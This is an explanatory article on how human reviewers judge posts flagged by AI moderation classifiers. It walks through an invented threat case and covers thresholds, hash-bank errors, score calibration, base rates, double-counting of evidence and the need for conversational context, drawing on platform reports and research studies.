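# What a Human Reviewer Should See Before Removing a Post or Account Flagged by an AI Classifier

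## How does a flagged post reach a human reviewer?

Content moderation means deciding what an online platform keeps up, restricts or takes down. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. A classifier, a program that estimates whether a post or account breaks a given rule, checks new material as it arrives and flags possible violations. Some of these go to a human reviewer, who decides whether the classifier was right. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine-learning classifiers in moderation to around 2016. The older ones are mostly small models that engineers trained on examples of one kind of violation. Newer ones are often large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which can apply a policy more or less as written.

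Both classifiers and human reviewers can mistakenly take down something that the rules allow (a wrong removal) or leave up something that the rules forbid (a missed violation). Human reviewers are most useful on posts whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom. Even then, they can only do better than the classifier if the review screen shows information that helps them judge the post.

### From posting to appeal

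In a hypothetical case, a user on a large social platform replies "you're dead tonight" to another user's post. The account is seven years old and has two strikes, which are recorded violations that count towards penalties on the account. Its owner also uses it to run a sports club's page.

A threat classifier gives the reply a score of 0.91. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher one means that the program rates a violation as more likely. On its own a score does nothing. Staff at the platform set thresholds, the values above which something happens, and on this invented platform there are two:

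- At 0.97 or above, software removes the post at once, and no person looks at it unless the user complains.
- From 0.80 up to 0.97, the post goes into a queue for human review.
- Below 0.80 nothing happens, unless another user reports the post.

The thresholds staff set determine how many posts people review. If staff lower the upper threshold, the software removes more posts without human review, and wrong removals increase. If they raise the lower threshold, the queue gets shorter but more real threats stay online. The reply, which scored 0.91, enters the queue with a flag, a signal that it may break a rule and needs action or review.

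Flags come from user reports and hash matching as well as from classifiers. In hash matching, software compares uploaded files with stored fingerprints of material that someone has already judged to break a rule. This works well for a known terrorist video but can't catch a new three-word reply. Whole accounts can be flagged too. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, describes a system that looks for impersonators by combining profile details with posting patterns.

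The reply then enters a reviewer's queue. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes this stage as it stood before the company's latest changes. Reviewers evaluate the posts in their queues one by one. Sometimes looking at the post is enough, as with an image of adult nudity. Bullying is harder to judge because it often depends on a personal relationship, so Meta sends those posts to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. They can escalate a case to specialists or to the team that writes the policy. Meta also gives reviewers extra information "when necessary", such as a note explaining that some people use a slur against others while others use the same word with pride about themselves. Such a note gives background on the word but doesn't show the conversation in which somebody used it.

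Some posts now go through another filter before they reach a reviewer. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, a public-radio report, quotes Meta as saying that it uses LLMs to remove posts from review queues when it is "highly confident" they break no rule, so that reviewers can spend their time on likelier violations. If the filter makes a mistake, it can remove a real threat from the queue before any reviewer reads it.

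When the reviewer reaches the reply, she opens the case view, the screen that shows the flagged item and any information that comes with it, and picks an outcome. If she acts against the post, the platform sends the user a notice, which should name the rule and the post. The user can then appeal, first to the platform and in some cases to an outside body, such as the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review a selection of its decisions. European law gives users further rights. Human review can also come after removal. If the reply had scored 0.98, software would have removed it, and a person would have had no chance to read it until an appeal.

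### Paid reviewers and volunteers

Most people who review flagged posts for a large platform do it as a job, and many work for outside contractors. They go through queues of posts by strangers and apply rules somebody else wrote. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that her work involved pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. A reviewer with that queue has no particular reason to know how members of one sports club talk to each other.

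On Reddit, and in many Facebook groups and Discord servers, volunteer moderators run their own communities and add their own rules to the platform's. They often read the conversation anyway and may recognise the people in it. This helps them judge a reply like the invented one, but moderators who know the members can also have friends and enemies among them. They can act only within their own community, so closing an account across the whole service is left to the company.

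| Action | Paid reviewer for a platform | Volunteer moderator of a community |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | Closes the flag | Approves the post |
| Label | Adds a notice or a warning screen | Adds a tag, where the service offers one |
| Limit | Cuts the post's reach or restricts who can view it | Locks the replies |
| Remove | Takes the post off the platform | Takes the post out of the community |
| Strike | Records a violation against the account | Can warn the user or keep a note, with no effect elsewhere |
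| Suspend | Blocks the account for a fixed time | Bans the user from the community for a fixed time |
| Disable | Closes the account permanently | Can ban the user from the community permanently, but cannot close the account |

A paid reviewer might not be able to choose every option on this list. On a platform with automatic penalties, she picks the rule that the post broke, and software adds the strike and determines the penalty. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did a YouTuber lose their channel after a Hellraiser gameplay upload?* describes YouTube's system as one warning followed by three strikes with growing penalties, ending in termination. The article, from a gaming site, takes its account of the rules from another website. YouTube can skip these steps for the worst material, such as child exploitation. If the invented platform works similarly and both old strikes still count, removing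 the three-word post would also close the seven-year-old account.

*Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that YouTube is testing an alternative to termination for some channels that face it over spam. The owner gets 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos, or can delete every video and keep the subscribers. The test covers only certain spam violations, so it would not help someone accused of making a threat.

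### What people still decide

In January 2025, Meta said it would try to reduce wrong removals by seeking the agreement of more than one reviewer before taking some posts down, and by using LLMs "to provide a second opinion on some content" (quoted in Bernard). At that point, the LLMs were meant to check decisions that a person or another system had already made.

LLMs took over roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. It made the policy public in March 2026 as "AI-first enforcement". The rollout is happening in phases, and Meta says it will switch to a model only after that model has consistently beaten the existing systems in testing. People will still write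 the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make some individual decisions.

Meta's policy page describes people as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement", which means permanent removal rather than suspension. Meta's launch announcement (2026) says only that people will "play a key role in how we make" such decisions, which could mean much less than having the final say. In neither document does Meta promise that a person will read an appeal against the removal of a single post or the strike that comes with it. In the invented case, on a platform with Meta's policy, software could therefore take down the reply and reject the first appeal, and the user would be guaranteed a human reviewer only when appealing the permanent removal of the account.

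Meta defends its new tools on grounds of accuracy. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. These are the company's own figures, and they are hard to use without the tests behind them. The size of the improvement depends on how often reviewers are wrong. If they get 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models make 13 fewer mistakes, but if they get 20 wrong, the models make only two or three fewer. The 13% figure also doesn't separate wrong removals from missed violations, and it depends on what counted as a mistake. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which is sensible, but if those reviewers judged the post without the conversation around it, a model could agree with them perfectly and still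 miss the same context.

Meta's results for particular areas are more striking. In early tests, a model for adult sexual solicitation caught twice as much violating content as review teams did and cut mistakes by more than 60%. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. A third stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer by itself. These gains are plausible, but they mostly involve problems where the evidence is a pattern in account data or where the same trick is repeated thousands of times. Meta's examples include no threats or bullying between people who may know each other, although the company had used bullying in 2024 to show why some posts need a human reviewer.

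Meta also publishes a broader error figure. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1%, and that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in the following quarter. Both percentages are shares of everything posted, including posts no one would ever flag. Someone whose post has just been removed wants to know what share of removals are wrong, which these upper limits don't establish. If the true values were close to the limits, about one removal in ten would be wrong, or upwards of a hundred million in a quarter.

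Users describe appeals differently. In Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, a Colorado woman says her appeal was rejected immediately and that "no one looked into it". In TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, another woman's appeal was rejected within minutes. A researcher's public comment to the Oversight Board (2026) reports that for some participants, the appeal button did nothing or opened a blank page. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

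These complaints probably shouldn't count much against the 13%. The press hears from people who lose an account unfairly but not from people whose scammers disappear, so the stories can't give an error rate. Roberts also pointed out that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times raised with the company, so those cases don't test the new models. The complaints are stronger evidence against the promise about appeals. A user can't know who read an appeal, but a refusal within minutes leaves little time for a person to have studied the case. Either no person made the decision, or somebody did and had almost nothing to look at. Constantin writes that Meta's March plan handed appeals to AI as well, which conflicts with the company's own page, and it is difficult to tell from outside which describes the ordinary case.

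Some of Meta's own staff are doubtful. One insider in The Decoder's account says that the models still remove harmless posts, or hide them without telling the user, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The Oversight Board's co-chairs are more hopeful. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say the approach could reduce wrong removals, improve explanations to users and spare reviewers from watching the worst material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they ask Meta to publish its test results, since its accuracy claims remain unverified until it does.

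TikTok is moving the same way. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The figure leaves out flagged videos that people reviewed and kept up, and the other 3% or less of removals could still exceed five million videos. But TikTok has fewer people to review videos. It announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reports another 250 job cuts in the United States, which the company attributed to a reorganisation for efficiency.

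### The reply on the screen

The invented platform still sends posts with middle scores to human reviewers, so one of them opens the reply. If her case view shows only the three words, she can't know about the sports club, the seven years or the two strikes, and she can't read the post that the reply answers.

A reviewer who sees only the words "You're dead tonight" can't tell whether they are a threat. The message has a target and a time, but people also write this sort of thing to their friends. If the reviewer leaves up a real threat, somebody could get hurt within hours, and if she removes a joke, she adds a third strike to an account she has never looked at.

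## What did the classifier examine, and what does its score mean?

The reviewer in the invented case sees a three-word reply and a score of 0.91. Suppose the platform adds a line to her case view listing the threat classifier's inputs: the text of the reply and the account's strike record. The classifier did not use the parent thread, meaning the post that the reply answers and the conversation around it.

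From that line she can tell that the score isn't based on what the other user wrote, so even a 0.99 couldn't settle whether the two were joking. She can also tell that the score already includes the strikes. If she counts them again, she will overestimate the danger, perhaps by enough that she removes the account.

### What a flag rests on

Most flags rest on only part of a post. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, and its guide lists the inputs used for each category of harm. The model accepts text and images but not audio. It uses both text and images to score violence and self-harm, but only text to score harassment, hate and threats. If a platform submits an image with no text, the model returns a score of 0 for those text-only categories. A reviewer who saw that 0 beside a photo of a handwritten death threat might think the model had found no threat, when it had never checked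 the photo for threats. The case view should show "not examined" instead. OpenAI's output has a field listing the input types behind each score, so a platform using this model could do this fairly easily.

The guide also gives an example of an image flag on a single frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is reasonable for the picture, but a reviewer can't tell from one frame whether the violence is staged. They need to see the surrounding clip.

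Other kinds of flag have their own gaps, and the case view should name them.

| Flag | What it rests on | What it leaves out | What the case view should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of the post | Pictures, tone of voice, usually the parent thread | The passage that raised the score, and any machine translation next to the original |
| Image or video classifier | A picture, or frames from a video | Often the caption, the sound and the other frames | The frame and its time in the video |
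| Audio classifier | The sound, or a transcript of it | What is on screen, and tone if it used a transcript | The clip, and the transcript with doubtful words marked |
| Account signals | Logins, profile details, posting patterns | The reason for the pattern, such as a new phone or a fan page | Which signals counted, and their dates |
| Hash match | A stored fingerprint of a file | The caption, the purpose of the post, and whether the stored file breaks a rule | The stored file, the rule, the date of storage and the results of earlier appeals |
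| Language model with a policy | The policy text and whatever else staff put in the prompt | Everything outside the prompt | The version of the policy, the clause applied and the material in the prompt |

Every flag should also show the rule and the model version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns developers that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. A score of 0.91 might therefore mean something different in October than it did in March, even for the same sentence.

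A score also doesn't show how well the classifier handles the post's language. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before, but a model can cover a language and still handle its jokes and insults badly. If the classifier scored a machine translation, a reviewer who reads only that translation will repeat any mistake in it.

Accuracy also differs a lot between rules. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's results on text for each category. The measure combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rule) with the share of violations caught, across all possible thresholds, and a perfect model would get 1. The model gets 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, its lowest result. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public datasets,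 so they don't describe newer models or any particular platform. Still, a classifier's accuracy on nudity gives a reviewer little reason to trust it equally on threats.

### One stored image and 215 appeals

A hash match is strong evidence that the user posted an image stored in the database, because the software only has to establish that two files are the same or nearly so. This can make it look like the safest kind of flag, but a match doesn't show that the image belonged in the database.

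The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020. It was drawn in the style of the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, one of the company's stores of hashed material. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank meant for material on criminal organisations. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rule against incitement to violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

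Meta had used the same bank to remove the cartoon from other people's posts. Of these users, 215 appealed and 210 won, an overturn rate of 98%. But the image stayed in the bank after the successful appeals, so it could trigger more removals. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board took the case, which implies that the five failed appeals should have succeeded too. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, so the public can't know how many affected users never appealed.

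Meta had safeguards. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, and the successful appeals alerted engineers around the time the user lost the post, but the image was still in the bank a month later. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams use. After a small number of successful appeals, it pauses enforcement on a cluster of matching content so that staff can look again. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks, which protect cleared images from further removals. The company expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker, but it refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context. That isn't a very good reason, because the Board had asked for rates by policy and Meta could have published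 the context with them.

Outsiders know little about where a stored image comes from. CDT (2022), a digital-rights organisation, said in its comment on the case that it was unclear whether Meta's bank included hashes from a database that several companies share. This matters to a reviewer because a mistake in a shared database may have come from another company's rules.

If the case view had shown the results of earlier appeals, a reviewer on the hundredth appeal could have seen that almost all of them had succeeded. She could then have asked someone to remove the cartoon from the bank, which would have helped far more people than restoring one more copy.

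The absence of a match is also weak evidence. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated sexual image of an Indian woman that a user reported to Meta for pornography. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image and added it to a bank only after the Oversight Board selected the case. Until then, copies of the image would not have matched anything in that bank, even though the image broke the rules.

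### How often is a flag right?

With a classifier, the chance that a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all posts that really break the rule. Suppose that people write 1,000,000 posts on the invented platform and 1,000 of them are real threats. The threat classifier catches 90% of the threats and flags only 0.1% of the harmless posts. The flags then come out as follows:

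- Right flags: 90% of 1,000 threats = 900
- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 999,000 harmless posts = 999
- Precision: 900 / (900 + 999) = 47%

More than half the flags are wrong, although the classifier makes a mistake on only about one post in 900. Harmless posts are so common that even a tiny error rate on them produces as many wrong flags as there are threats. A program that never flagged anything would get 99.9% of posts right, slightly more than this classifier's 99.89%, so a reviewer can't use overall accuracy to judge whether a flag is likely to be correct.

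The same classifier's precision depends heavily on how common threats are. If only 100 of the million posts were threats, it would flag 90 posts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, for a precision of 8%. With 10,000 threats, its precision would be 90%. So a reviewer needs to know how often flags from this classifier have been right recently, in this queue and for this rule. A figure from the vendor's tests is enough only if the vendor tested on a similar mix of posts.

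The score doesn't give this figure either. A score of 0.91 means a 91% probability only if the classifier is calibrated on this kind of post, meaning that about 91 of every 100 such posts scoring around 0.91 break the rule. Staff can check this by collecting posts with similar scores, having careful reviewers judge them with full context, and counting how many break the rule.

The invented classifier would fail the check. It flags posts that score 0.80 or more, so if its scores were calibrated, at least 80% of its flags would be right. Only 47% are right, so the scores of flagged posts are far too high on average, though some might be accurate.

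The training data can cause this. Because violations are rare, engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of violating and harmless posts so that it has enough examples of violations. Suppose they never correct the scores afterwards. A score of 0.91 then corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 that a post is a threat, if half of all posts are threats. On a platform where one post in 1,000 is a threat, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and evidence that multiplies them by 10 gives a probability of about 1%. The score would be far too high even though the classifier gave the evidence the correct weight.

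*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) also found varying degrees of miscalibration in language models that screen chatbot conversations for harmful material. Several, including three versions of Llama Guard, tended to be overconfident, while others, such as Aegis Guard, did not. Adjusting the scores afterwards helped, though the best method differed between users' prompts and chatbots' answers. The tests didn't include social media posts and the models are now old, so the results don't show how far off a current platform's scores are. They do suggest that a platform should check calibration separately for each kind of text.

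OpenAI has warned against reading its moderation scores as probabilities, according to earlier documentation quoted in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. Its current guide describes each score as the model's "confidence", which a reviewer could easily take for a probability.

Even a calibrated score needs a definition of what it predicts. Perspective API, a scoring service for online comments, estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, including on whether they were comfortable seeing the comment online at all. The probability that readers will find a post toxic is a poor substitute for the probability that it breaks a platform's rule on threats. Sites that use Perspective will soon need to check again what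 their scores predict, because the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as its last day. They can't assume that a threshold chosen for Perspective will work with its replacement.

### Giving the classifier more context

A platform could reduce the gaps by giving the classifier more information. Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*. They trained several small neural networks with varied inputs to predict whether moderators at the Austrian newspaper Der Standard had deleted a comment.

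A network that used only the comment was right 66.1% of the time. Adding the article's title raised accuracy to 69.9%, and adding its topic section raised it to 70.3%. The best network also used the share of the user's earlier posts that moderators had left online, and reached 73.3%. That network also had a more advanced design, so the last three points can't be attributed to the user's history alone. None of the networks received the comment that the user was answering, although the dataset records it.

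Context didn't help the one large language model in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was right 63.2% of the time on the comment alone and 62.6% with the title added. When the researchers added a summary of the forum's rules and asked for an explanation, the model caught 81.6% of the deleted comments, but only 57.1% of the comments it flagged had been deleted. Half the comments in the dataset had been deleted, so flagging every comment would have given a precision of about 50%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Krejca and colleagues point out that newer models may use context better. The result is best read as a warning that putting the policy in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model applies it well.

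Because of the half-and-half split, the study's precision figures also don't apply to a real forum. Moderators had deleted only about 6% of the comments in the full collection, and the researchers dropped most of the others to balance the data. The best network had a precision of 73.4% on the balanced data. If it made errors at the same rates on the full collection, its precision would fall to roughly 15%, meaning about six in seven flags would be wrong.

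Context improves a classifier's results modestly, but using someone's past removals creates a new difficulty. The score then already includes information that a reviewer may be about to look up.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the invented case, suppose 47% is the right estimate for the reply once the classifier has taken the strikes into account. Suppose also that the strikes triple the odds of a real threat, though their actual value as evidence is a separate matter. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so 47% corresponds to odds of about 900 to 999.

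Without the strikes, the odds would have been 300 to 999, or a 23% chance of a threat. The classifier has already tripled those odds because of the strikes, which raises the chance to 47%. If the reviewer then triples the odds again for the same strikes, she gets 2,700 to 999, or 73%. She goes from thinking a threat is slightly less likely than not to being fairly confident of one, though she has learned nothing that the score didn't already include.

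She could also make the opposite mistake. If she assumed the classifier had used the strikes when it hadn't, she would stay at 47% when she should have moved to 73%. She can't avoid both errors just by being careful, because she needs to know whether the classifier used the strikes, and her screen has to show that.

A reviewer can also double-count the words of the post. She reads "dead tonight" and feels alarmed, then takes the high score as confirmation. But the same two words probably produced the score, so her agreement with the classifier means less than it would if the two judgments were based on different evidence.

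Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found this kind of error among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

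AI help improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. This is a concern for content moderation because platforms tend to send people the cases on which the classifier is least sure. The results may not apply to moderators, and the researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five specialists, since a definitive test often doesn't exist. But the main finding was that radiologists gained from information the AI lacked and gained nothing on average from the AI's opinion, which is a good reason to use space in the case view for context.

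A more accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily fix this. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who adds an AI's evidence to her own. Some of the AI's evidence may overlap with what she already has. If she ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight, then once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because she has more evidence to count twice. Overlap causes two problems in a related model, presented in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The person gets less new evidence from the AI, and she double-counts the evidence they share. Neither problem occurs when the AI and the person hold entirely separate evidence.

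The evidence for Kong and colleagues' model is weaker than the theory behind it. They applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. With trust that low, the model predicts harm from a better AI only when the overlap between the person's information and the AI's is above about 86%. The overlap in the data was too small to tell how well people allowed for it, so the study is better evidence that people underuse AI advice than that they double-count shared information. But the overlap could easily exceed 86% on a bare review screen, where the reviewer sees only the reply and the strike record, which is everything the classifier had.

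### Telling people what the model lacked

The obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer what the classifier did and didn't use. Experiments give this some support, but the details matter.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people estimate house prices differently when told about "unobservables", facts that affect the outcome but that the model doesn't have. The 664 participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's estimate of its price, then made their own estimate. The researchers had hidden three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. One group wasn't told this. Another read a notice about it once, at the start of training. A third read the notice at the start and then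 saw the three facts highlighted for every house.

Participants with more experience browsing houses had often ignored the model, but when they saw the repeated notices, they combined its estimate with the facts it lacked. One said they started from the model's price and then adjusted for the bathrooms and materials. But neither kind of notice significantly improved accuracy. The single notice increased errors among less experienced participants, perhaps because they knew the model was missing something and adjusted for it badly.

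This result suggests that the line in the invented case view may not help, but the participants' task was easy in some respects. They had only eight facts to consider, and during training they learned the true price after every guess. People in all three groups, including those who got no notice, beat the model by thousands of dollars per house, so most had probably worked out for themselves that bathrooms mattered. Moderators often have more to look through and may never find out whether a threat was real. A notice could help them more, although the experiment didn't test that.

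In a newer and more encouraging study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted the demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to average their own guess with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. This increased their errors by 20% to 61%. Showing them which features the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it used them. In a further experiment, training participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, instead of averaging, cut errors by 34%.

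Under that last approach, a reviewer would start from the flag's measured precision of 47% and ask what information she has that the classifier lacked. If she has none, she has no good reason to move far from that figure, but she may have a very good reason if she can see the parent thread.

Showing reviewers information doesn't ensure that they use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared how much useful information people's decisions contained before and after they saw an AI's predictions. The decisions of people working alone contained about 15% of the available information, the AI's predictions contained about 65%, and the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. Seeing the predictions didn't lead people to use the other signals in front of them.

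Together, the experiments support putting a specific notice on each case rather than giving a general warning during training. A reviewer who sees "This classifier did not use the parent thread" next to the thread has something to check, while "AI can make mistakes" leaves her to guess which way to adjust. Designers also have to decide whether she should read the notice before or after forming her own view, since the score beside it may sway her.

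### How sure does the reviewer need to be?

Even a reviewer who knows the exact probability that a post breaks the rule still has to decide whether to remove it. The right threshold for removal depends on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be that probability, C1 the harm of a wrong removal, and C2 the harm of a missed violation.

If she removes the post, she makes a mistake only when it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If she leaves it up, she makes a mistake only when it is a violation, and the expected cost is *p* × C2. Removal is the cheaper choice when:

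(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), and therefore:

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Agarwal and colleagues apply the same rule to diagnoses but state it in odds. Under their rule, a doctor should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case.

Suppose that wrongly removing a post does 1 unit of harm and leaving up a real threat does 4. The reviewer should then remove the post if the probability that it is a real threat is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The reply is at 47%, so the reviewer should remove it. If the decision would instead close a seven-year-old account with a club's page attached, and wrongly closing it would do 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 4), or 71%, and the reviewer should leave the account open.

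But if the reviewer counts the strikes twice, her 47% becomes 73%, just above the 71% threshold for closing the account, and she closes it. She might not realise she is making this decision, because on the invented platform removing the reply automatically closes the account. She would then apply the 20% threshold for removing a reply to a decision that requires 71%, so the case view has to show her what the removal will trigger.

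The formula is useful mainly because using it requires people to state how bad they consider each kind of error. With a threshold of 20%, about four in five removals of posts just above the threshold will be wrong. A platform might defend that error rate for threats, but it should know that it has chosen it, and users whose jokes are removed may not agree that their loss counts as 1.

The formula also leaves a lot out. It adds up harms as if they fell on one person, although a missed threat harms its target and a wrongly removed joke harms its author. It treats all missed violations as equally harmful, although a rule against threats can cover both a murder plan and a heated insult. It treats each decision as separate, although one mistake can spread through a hash bank to many other users, as the Colombian cartoon shows. And it offers only two choices, although the platform might be able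 to limit who can view the reply while someone checks it.

The most important omission in this case is the reviewer's option to gather more evidence before deciding. At 47%, one more piece of evidence could easily move her estimate below 20% or above 71%. If the other user had just written "bet you can't beat us at the club quiz", the probability of a real threat would fall sharply. Opening the parent thread, which the classifier never used, would take her perhaps half a minute.

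## How much of the conversation does the reviewer need?

Suppose the platform now shows the parent post above the three-word reply. It could be either of these:

- "Rematch at nine. Bring a better team this time."
- "I've left him. I'm moving my things out tonight."

The comment "you're dead tonight" is ordinary trash talk under a post about an upcoming online game, but under a post about a break-up it could be a threat from a former partner who knows where the other user will be that evening.

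The reviewer can roughly estimate the difference. She starts with a 47% chance that the reply is a real threat, or odds of 900 to 999, and she can treat the parent post as new evidence because the classifier never used it. If harmless flagged replies are 30 times as likely as real threats to follow a post about a match, seeing such a post lowers the odds to 900 to 29,970, or about 3%. If real threats are five times as likely as harmless flagged replies to follow a post about a break-up, seeing one raises the odds to 4,500 to 999, or about 82%.

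Nobody has measured the ratios of 30 and 5, so it helps to check whether other values would change the decisions. If the ratio were 4 instead of 30, the match version would still come out at 18%, below the 20% threshold for removing a reply. The break-up version was already above that threshold before she read the parent. It also passes the 71% threshold for closing the account, but only if the true ratio is higher than about 2.8, and the guess of 5 is a poor basis for closing a seven-year-old account.

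### What the post above can settle

Sometimes the parent comment shows whom a reply is about. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, give the example of a Reddit reply that reads "A brick is more effective." On its own, the reply could be about building a wall, but the parent comment said that a woman needed to be hit in the face with a chair.

The parent comment can also show that the user is quoting. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a moderator who reads "Keep the hell out" without knowing that the previous user had asked for the title of a film. With slurs, the conversation can show whether someone was using the word about themselves or repeating it to object to it.

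Users who answer abuse often sound abusive themselves. Yu and colleagues' annotators read "You're a sick person" as hate until they saw the comment it answered, a crude remark about incest pornography. They then read the reply as a rebuke. A reviewer who sees only the reply could easily punish the person who objected.

Banter is the most important case for the invented reply. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) describes a Twitter user who joked about the angry, sweary phone call he was about to make over an unanswered email. Somebody replied, also swearing, that they were hanging up. Without the first tweet, the second looks like real aggression.

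Any objection from the target would come after the flagged post. Ellen Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote in 2018 that reviewers sometimes received extra information, such as comments on the reported post (Silver, in *Hard Questions*). Those comments could show that a target was upset, but they don't include the post that a flagged reply was answering, so a reviewer judging a reply needs to see what came before it as well as what came after.

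Even the full thread leaves out a lot. Under the break-up post, the reviewer can't tell whether the reply comes from the former partner or from a friend planning a long night out. The two people may have exchanged private messages an hour earlier or had a fight at the club. If the target answers "haha", she may be amused or trying not to make things worse. If she doesn't answer, she may not have seen the reply.

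The case view should let a reviewer record that she doesn't have enough context to decide. *Digital Guardians* (2025) uses German news comments from a dataset of 34,223 texts. Professional moderators and other experts labelled the texts as hate speech or not, and recorded separately whether they had enough context. One text breaks off mid-word (in translation, "We're just being p"). Its annotator marked the context as insufficient but still labelled the text hate speech. A researcher can filter that label out of the dataset later, but on a platform it would take down a post. Choosing "not enough context" should therefore open more of the conversation or pass the case to someone else.

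### What moderators go looking for

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about the "modqueue", the list where Reddit collects posts and comments flagged by users or filters. The respondents moderated 408 communities between them and averaged 5.1 years of experience. Over 84% said they sometimes, often or almost always leave the queue for more context while reviewing a report.

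The moderators most often wanted the surrounding conversation, which they used to judge tone, see how a comment fitted into a discussion and spot an argument that was getting worse. Others checked the author's past conduct or looked up how the team had handled similar cases, and a moderator of a book community searched the web to check whether a cover belonged to a real book. When asked directly, 58% said they consult fellow moderators during review and 38% said they don't.

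Reddit has tried to make these trips out of the queue unnecessary. In its newest desktop version, clicking a flagged item opens a panel with excerpts of the discussion around it, and clicking a username opens another with that person's activity in the community. Moderators who used this version still described leaving the queue for the same information. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest that these moderators may not know about the panels, may not trust them, or may do their careful reviewing in another version of the site.

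The 84% is imperfect evidence about the panels, though. Of the 110 respondents, 72 used the mobile app, which has no such panels, and 53 used the old desktop site. Many used more than one version, and respondents weren't asked which they were using when they went looking for context.

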